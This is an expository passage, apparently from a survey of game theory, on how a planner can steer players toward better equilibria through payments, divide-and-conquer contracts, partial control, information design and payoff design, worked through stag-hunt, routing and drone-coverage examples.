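Suppose the planner offers a bonus to each hunter who hunts stag. A hunter who leaves hare-hare alone now loses 40 minus the bonus, and one who leaves stag-stag alone loses 25 plus the bonus. The two losses are equal at a bonus of 7.5, the same threshold as in global games. Any higher bonus makes stag risk-dominant, so the total cost can be just over 15 if both hunt stag. But at a bonus of 8, hare-hare is still an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to stag alone would lose 32.

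The planner can remove the hare-hare equilibrium by offering just one hunter more than 40 to hunt stag. Stag is then dominant for that hunter. The partner can work this out and prefers 90 from stag to 65 from hare, so stag-stag is the only outcome left. Offering both hunters more than 40 would cost twice as much and lead to the same outcome.

If the planner can also charge fees, she can recover much of the money. The second hunter gains 25 by joining a partner who is sure to hunt stag, so he will still join if she charges him slightly less than 25.

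| Payment to first hunter | Payment to second hunter | Net cost | Final payoffs | Hare-hare still an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 90, 90 | yes |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 97.5, 97.5 | yes, but no longer risk-dominant |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 130, 90 | no |
| 40 | −25 | 15 | 130, 65 | no |

Each payment in the last three rows has to be slightly higher than shown. The second and fourth rows cost the same because in both, the planner has to make up the difference in potential between hare-hare and stag-stag, which is 15.

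### Divide and conquer

Economists call the last two schemes in the table divide-and-conquer contracts. In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) studied a principal who trades with several agents and can't coordinate them on her preferred equilibrium. If the agents' actions reinforce each other, any contracts that leave a single equilibrium must put the agents in some order. The first agent accepts no matter what the others do, the second accepts once sure that the first will, and so on.

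Suppose each of the fifteen students in the minimum-effort game can choose only 1 or 7. The planner must pay fourteen of them 60 cents each to choose 7, because each must be willing to do so even if someone later in the order chooses 1. The fifteenth gains 60 cents by also choosing 7, and the planner can collect that gain as a fee. The net cost is $7.80 a round, and the students' earnings before payments and fees rise by $9.00. With only two students, the planner would pay one 60 cents and collect 60 cents from the other, so the scheme would cost almost nothing.

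Such contracts treat identical people differently, and Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, proved that the cheapest scheme sometimes has to do this. Suppose effort costs each of two workers 1, and they get a reward only if their project succeeds. It succeeds with probability 1/4 if neither works, 1/2 if one does and 1 if both do. A worker who expects the other to work raises the chance of success by 1/2, so a reward of 2 is enough. A worker who expects the other to shirk raises it by only 1/4 and needs a reward of 4. With rewards of 2 each, both working and both shirking are equilibria. With rewards slightly above 4 and 2, both working is the only equilibrium. Winter shows that the cheapest scheme gives everyone a different reward exactly when the technology has increasing returns, as it does here.

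When the agents differ, the total payment can depend on which one the planner recruits first. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010) uses the example of a shopping mall. Suppose a department store and a small shop could each earn 10 elsewhere. The shop gains 6 if the department store is in the mall, and the department store gains 1 if the shop is. A planner who trusts them to coordinate pays the department store 9 and the shop 4, for a total of 13. A planner who doesn't can start with the department store, paying it 10 and the shop 4, for a total of 14. If she started with the shop, she would have to pay it 10 and the department store 9, for a total of 19.

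In general, the planner pays each agent the value of his outside option minus what he gains from the agents ahead of him in the order. Bernstein and Winter find the cheapest order by comparing agents in pairs and putting first the one who benefits the other more, although these comparisons can form cycles. They cite data on American malls where large anchor stores occupied over 58% of the space but paid only 10% of the rent. These figures fit the theory, but a store that attracts most of the customers could probably bargain for a low rent anyway.

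Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, proves that divide and conquer is optimal in a large class of potential games under assumptions much milder than extreme pessimism. A planner who expects the stag hunters to maximise the potential has to pay at least 15 to make stag-stag the maximiser, and divide and conquer does this for 15. A more pessimistic planner can't get stag-stag for less, and the same contracts still work for her because they don't rely on any expectation about which equilibrium the hunters choose. The theorem therefore holds for every belief at least as pessimistic as potential maximisation. Only a more optimistic planner might do better with other contracts, such as ones that pay nothing.

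Chan also allows players to respond to the potential with different strengths. The planner should then start with those who respond least, since a given payment has more effect on them. In one class of network games, a player's place in the order depends on how much they value their neighbours' actions relative to how much their own actions matter to those neighbours, and not on how many links they have.

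The planner could avoid most of the expense if she could make payments depend on what others do. Suppose she promises 41 to any hunter who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag is then dominant for both hunters, so both do it and she pays nothing. Deposit insurance protects banks in a similar way. But the promise must be credible, and with many players the planner might have to show that she could afford an enormous payout. Bernstein and Winter found no sign of such conditional payments in data on the leases of more than 2,500 mall stores.

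Ordinary divide and conquer relies on the second hunter knowing what the planner offered the first, since that is why he joins. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, show that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium if they are private and an agent who gets an unexpected offer doesn't change his beliefs about the offers to others. The planner may also be unable to contract with some players. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) studies how a principal can still guarantee a unique outcome when her contracts can't depend on what outsiders do, for example when a firm's customers might start a boycott.

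In laboratory experiments, a temporary payment can produce a lasting improvement in coordination. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper raised the reward for high effort and found that small increases improved coordination as much as large ones. When they later reduced the reward, groups that had reached higher effort mostly stayed there. A planner who only has to move people from one strict equilibrium to another can stop paying once they have moved.

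If the best outcome isn't an equilibrium, the planner has to keep paying people to sustain it. In *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination*, Anshelevich and Sekar (2018) study people who want to match others but also have their own tastes. Their algorithm finds an outcome in which nobody could more than double their payoff by switching alone. If that outcome's welfare is 30% of the optimum, payments worth at most 30% of the optimal welfare are enough to make the optimum an equilibrium. The payments don't rule out other equilibria.

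### Advice that only some people follow

A planner without money can still recommend an equilibrium. In 2009, Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour analysed campaigns that only a random share of players follow temporarily. The other players respond to what they see, and once the campaign ends, everyone is free to act selfishly.

The share of players who must follow the advice varies widely between games. When ten players all use the link priced at 10, one player moving to the link priced at 1 is enough to make the others want to join. If each player follows the advice with a probability of 30%, the campaign succeeds 97% of the time. Among 21 hunters who all hunt hare, at least 13 must follow the advice before the rest want to join them. The campaign then succeeds 19% of the time if each hunter follows the advice with a probability of 50%, and 94% of the time if that probability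 is 75%.

Balcan and her co-authors proved that the first pattern extends to all networks where players split costs equally. If a share α of the players follows the advice, the guarantee is at most on the order of 1/α times the price of stability. In games where people want to match their friends and differ from their enemies, advice achieves almost nothing if fewer than half follow it and nearly everything if more than half do. In some scheduling games, advice is not enough unless everyone follows it.

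### Controlling part of the traffic

A planner may also control some of the players outright, as a company controls its own delivery vans. In Stackelberg routing, the planner first assigns routes to her share of the traffic, and the remaining drivers then choose their own.

In Pigou's example, all drivers take the congestible road and spend an hour on it. If the planner sends a quarter of them to the slow road, the others need only 45 minutes, and the average travel time falls to just under 49 minutes. If she sends half of them there, the others need 30 minutes and the average is 45, which is optimal. The drivers she sends to the slow road still travel for an hour, as before.

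Roughgarden proved that on parallel roads, a planner who controls a share β of the traffic can keep total travel time to at most 1/β times the optimum, or 4/(3 + β) times if travel times are affine. The planner works out the optimal assignment, then uses the drivers they control to fill its slowest roads first. Later work showed that no bound that depends only on β holds for arbitrary networks.

Stackelberg routing corrects bad incentives, since Pigou's drivers have no better equilibrium to select. Control can also solve a selection problem, but the planner may need to control many of the players. In a two-player stag hunt, controlling one player is enough, because if one hunts stag, the other does best to hunt stag too. In a minimum-effort game with fifteen players, a planner who makes thirteen of them choose the highest effort still hasn't solved the problem, because each of the remaining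 two does best to choose it only if the other does.

### Deciding what players know

Suppose that in one season out of ten, deer are so plentiful that anyone who hunts stag gets an extra 50. In all other seasons the payoffs are the usual ones. Only the planner can tell which kind of season it is, and all she can do is send messages according to a rule that the hunters know.

The standard theory of information design assumes that players follow recommendations if obeying is each player's best choice when the others obey. Under this assumption, the planner could recommend stag in every season. But it is also an equilibrium for the hunters to ignore her and both hunt hare. A public announcement rules this out only if it makes them expect an extra payoff above 40, which makes stag dominant. She can make this announcement in every plentiful season and in a few normal ones, as long as the expected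 extra payoff stays above that level. Both hunters then hunt stag in almost 12.5% of all seasons.

Private messages can do far better. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, work out what a planner can guarantee when she expects the worst equilibrium. Each player in their games has two actions, and the one the planner prefers becomes more attractive as others choose it. There must also be some state in which that action is dominant for everyone. They replace ordinary obedience with a stronger condition, sequential obedience, which requires that the planner can order the players, perhaps at random, so that each is willing to follow the recommendation even if only those earlier in the order do.

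In the stag hunt, she can proceed as follows:

1. In the seasons when she wants stag, she tosses a coin to decide which hunter comes first.
2. She draws a whole number *m* from a very wide range, with each number slightly less likely than the one before. She privately gives *m* to the first hunter and *m* + 1 to the second.
3. She allows *m* = 1 only in plentiful seasons. A hunter who receives 1 therefore knows that deer are plentiful and hunts stag whatever his partner does.
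4. A hunter who receives 2 is about equally likely to be second, with a partner who has 1, or first, with a partner who has 3. Even if he counts only on a partner with a lower number, he expects stag with a probability of about one half. Stag is then the better choice if he expects an extra payoff above 7.5.
5. The same reasoning applies to a hunter who receives 3, then 4, and so on.

This is the infection argument that explained how hare spreads through a stag hunt, except that the planner starts the infection on purpose and makes stag spread instead. She can send numbers in just under two thirds of all seasons, because plentiful seasons then make up 15% of the total and the average extra payoff is 7.5. In the other seasons, she sends no number and the hunters hunt hare.

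The potential gives the same answer more directly. Stag-stag's potential is 85 above hare-hare's in plentiful seasons and 15 below it in normal ones. In a hundred seasons, the ten plentiful ones contribute 850, which can offset about 57 normal ones. In general, the planner should combine all the states in which her action has the higher potential with as many of the others as she can while keeping its potential higher on average. Morris and colleagues prove that this method is optimal if the potential and the planner's objective are convex, which roughly means that they reward having everyone choose the same action. Either everyone or no one then takes the action, even if the players' payoffs differ.

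Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, turn this into a fast algorithm. It scores each state, sorts the states and sets a cut-off, with a lottery for at most one state. The table applies the idea to a stag hunt with three kinds of season, where stag is sometimes less rewarding than usual.

| Extra payoff from stag | Share of seasons | Potential of stag-stag minus hare-hare | Welfare gained from stag-stag | Potential lost per unit of welfare | When the planner induces stag |
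|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 85 | 160 | none | always |
| 0 | 50% | −15 | 60 | 0.25 | always |
| −20 | 40% | −55 | 20 | 2.75 | 4.5% of the time |

The average welfare gain over hare-hare is about 46 per season. A planner who checked only ordinary obedience would recommend stag in every season and predict a gain of 54, but couldn't count on achieving it. Farhadi and Chli likewise found that designs based only on ordinary obedience overstate welfare in simulations of vaccination and technology adoption.

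Keeping people unsure of their place in the order can also make payments fairer, an improvement on divide and conquer that Morris and colleagues credit to Marina Halac and co-authors. In the ordinary stag hunt, the planner could send the same private numbers, offer slightly over 40 to a hunter who receives 1, which almost never happens, and offer slightly over 7.5 to everyone else. Stag-stag would be the only outcome, the expected cost would be about 15, and she would nearly always pay both hunters the same without charging anyone a fee. All these schemes depend on the hunters keeping their numbers private. If they shared them, they would usually find that neither had received 1, and hare-hare would be an equilibrium again.

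### A promise to speak if needed

With private messages alone, the pessimistic planner reaches stag-stag in two thirds of the seasons, while the optimistic one expects it in all of them. In *Informational Puts*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2023) prove that this kind of gap disappears if play continues over time and the planner can keep releasing information. In their model, all information is public, and a large population plays a coordination game in which each person can change action only at random moments.

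The planner says nothing as long as enough people choose her preferred action. If too few do, she releases a signal that will very probably make everyone slightly more confident but has a small chance of making them much less confident. Suppose hunters think there is a 10% chance that deer are plentiful. A signal might raise this to 10.1% with 98% probability and lower it to 5% otherwise.

The argument for why this works starts with hunters who are more than 80% sure that deer are plentiful. Their expected extra payoff is above 40, so stag is dominant. At a belief just below 80%, a hunter might worry that others will turn to hare. But he knows that if they do, the planner's next signal will very likely push the belief above 80%, and everyone who gets a turn after that will choose stag, so he chooses stag now. Since hunters also choose stag at beliefs just below 80%, the same argument applies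 to slightly lower beliefs, and so on down to the point where a hunter wouldn't choose stag even if everyone after him did.

The planner rarely has to send any signals, because the expectation that she would is enough. Koh and colleagues also show that she would want to keep her promise to send them if the occasion arose, which isn't always true of a promise to pay. Her signals always leave some uncertainty, so she still has something to reveal after bad news. The result assumes that the players all have the same payoffs and that the planner can always produce further evidence.

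### Congestion makes advice safer

The worst equilibrium matters less in games with congestion. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2026) studies games with a continuum of identical players and an uncertain state. If the potential is strictly concave in every state, each way of informing the players leads to only one equilibrium outcome. A planner who recommends roads to drivers can therefore achieve, at least approximately, any outcome in which each driver would want to follow the recommendation if the others did. If the potential is only weakly concave, there may be several equilibria, but they all have the same expected total payoff.

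One of their examples shows what can go wrong without concavity. People can stay out of a platform and get 1, or join it. If a share *y* joins, each member gets 4*y* or 4 − 4*y*, whichever is lower, so joining is worth most when half the population joins. In every equilibrium without recommendations, the average payoff is 1. A planner can raise it to 4/3 by telling everyone to stay out a third of the time and, the rest of the time, privately telling a random half to join. No one gains by disobeying if the others obey. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to ignore her and stay out, because joining alone is worth nothing, and then the average stays at 1.

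### Designing the payoffs

A planner with more power can set the payoffs, through taxes or by programming the players. It seems natural to make the potential equal to welfare by giving each player the change in total welfare that their action causes. In the example with four drivers, this means charging a toll on the narrow road equal to the delay that a driver causes the others. A second driver there would face 20 minutes of travel and a toll worth 10 minutes, which is worse than 25 minutes on the wide road. So only one driver takes the narrow road, and total travel time falls from 90 minutes to 85.

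In the stag hunt, the planner could pay each hunter the total welfare of both. Each would then get 180 at stag-stag, 120 at hare-hare and 85 at a mismatch. Stag-stag now has the higher potential and is risk-dominant. But if both are hunting hare, a hunter who switches to stag on his own still loses 35, so hare-hare remains a bad equilibrium.

Tolls can even strengthen a bad equilibrium. In the triangle network, all four players on detours were indifferent about travelling directly. With tolls equal to the delay each player causes, the detour costs two of them 4 each and the direct road would cost 5, so these two now strictly prefer the detour. The other two are still indifferent, and total travel cost is still 2.5 times the optimum. Dario Paccagnan and co-authors later found that in affine congestion games, such tolls raise the worst possible ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost from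 2.5 to 3, while tolls designed for the worst case lower it to about 2.01. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) shows how to compute incentives designed for the worst case with a linear program. Ordinary smoothness bounds are too loose for this because players' costs no longer add up to the social cost once they include tolls.

Protecting players against the worst equilibrium can make the best one worse. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, study machines such as drones that watch the edge of a wildfire. Each drone picks a sector from its own list, and welfare is the total value of the sectors that at least one drone watches. A drone that watches a sector alone gets the sector's full value. When two drones watch the same sector, each gets a share *s* of that value, which the designer sets.

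With *s* = 0, each drone gets what it adds to welfare. Suppose drone 1 can watch sector A or B, worth 1 each, while drone 2 can watch A or a sector worth nothing. If drone 1 watches A, drone 2 gets nothing either way and may stay at the worthless sector, so the drones cover a total value of 1 when they could cover 2. With *s* = 1/2, drone 2 joins drone 1 at A, drone 1 then moves to B, and they cover both A and B.

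But now suppose that drone 1 can watch only A, and drone 2 can watch A or a sector worth 0.4. With *s* = 0, drone 2 takes the other sector and total value is 1.4. With *s* = 1/2, it prefers its half share of A, and the total is only 1. This is the only equilibrium, so no selection can repair it. For games in which at most two drones can reach any one sector, the formulas of Ramaswamy and colleagues give these guarantees, as shares of the highest possible welfare:

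| Share *s* | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% |

If any number of drones can choose the same sector, no payoff rule can guarantee more than 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the maximum welfare in the worst equilibrium. Any rule that achieves this also lowers the guarantee for the best equilibrium to 63%. Giving every drone the total welfare as its payoff guarantees only 50% in the worst equilibrium.

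The trade-off comes from the drones' limited information. If each drone also learns roughly how valuable the best unwatched sector in the system is, the designer can switch between the two kinds of payoff as needed. This guarantees 63% in the worst equilibrium and 100% in the best.

Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and Lazos (2018), in *The Pareto Frontier of Inefficiency in Mechanism Design*, found a similar trade-off in auctions that assign tasks to machines, where the aim is to finish all the tasks early. Suppose there are ten tasks, and one machine needs 9 hours for each while nine others need 10. In a first-price auction, each task goes to the lowest bidder, which is paid its bid. The fastest machine wins every task and takes 90 hours, although the ten machines could have finished in 10 hours by taking one task each.

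In a second-price auction, the winner is paid the second-lowest bid. In one equilibrium, each machine bids zero for one task and a very high price for the others, so each does one task. But a machine that needs 1,000 hours for a task can also win it by bidding zero, because no other machine wants to undercut that bid. The best equilibrium is therefore excellent, but the worst can be arbitrarily bad. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues design a family of auctions in which a reserve price sets the trade-off between the guarantees for the best and worst equilibria.

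### When a policy's benefit depends on the equilibrium

An analyst who compares outcomes with and without a policy has to assume which equilibrium is played in each case, and these assumptions can determine whether the policy appears to help. Nakajima (2026), in *When Does Information Sharing Improve Decentralized Discovery?*, gives an example with two searchers and two places, one of which holds a prize. Each searcher gets a clue that is right 60% of the time, then searches one place. They split the prize if both find it. With some probability the two clues come from the same source, and otherwise they are independent. The policy makes the searchers share their clues.

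Nakajima first assumes that the searchers behave identically and, after sharing their clues, choose where to look based only on how likely each place is to hold the prize. Sharing then makes discovery more likely if the probability that the clues have a common source is above about 54% but below 100%. At 80%, for instance, sharing raises the chance that someone finds the prize from 71.3% to 71.7%. If the clues are always independent, sharing lowers that chance from 84% to 72%, because two searchers who see the same evidence more often make the same mistake.

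But without sharing, there is also an equilibrium in which one searcher always goes to the first place and the other to the second. They ignore their clues and find the prize every time. An analyst who assumes this equilibrium would conclude that sharing can't help, whatever the source of the clues.
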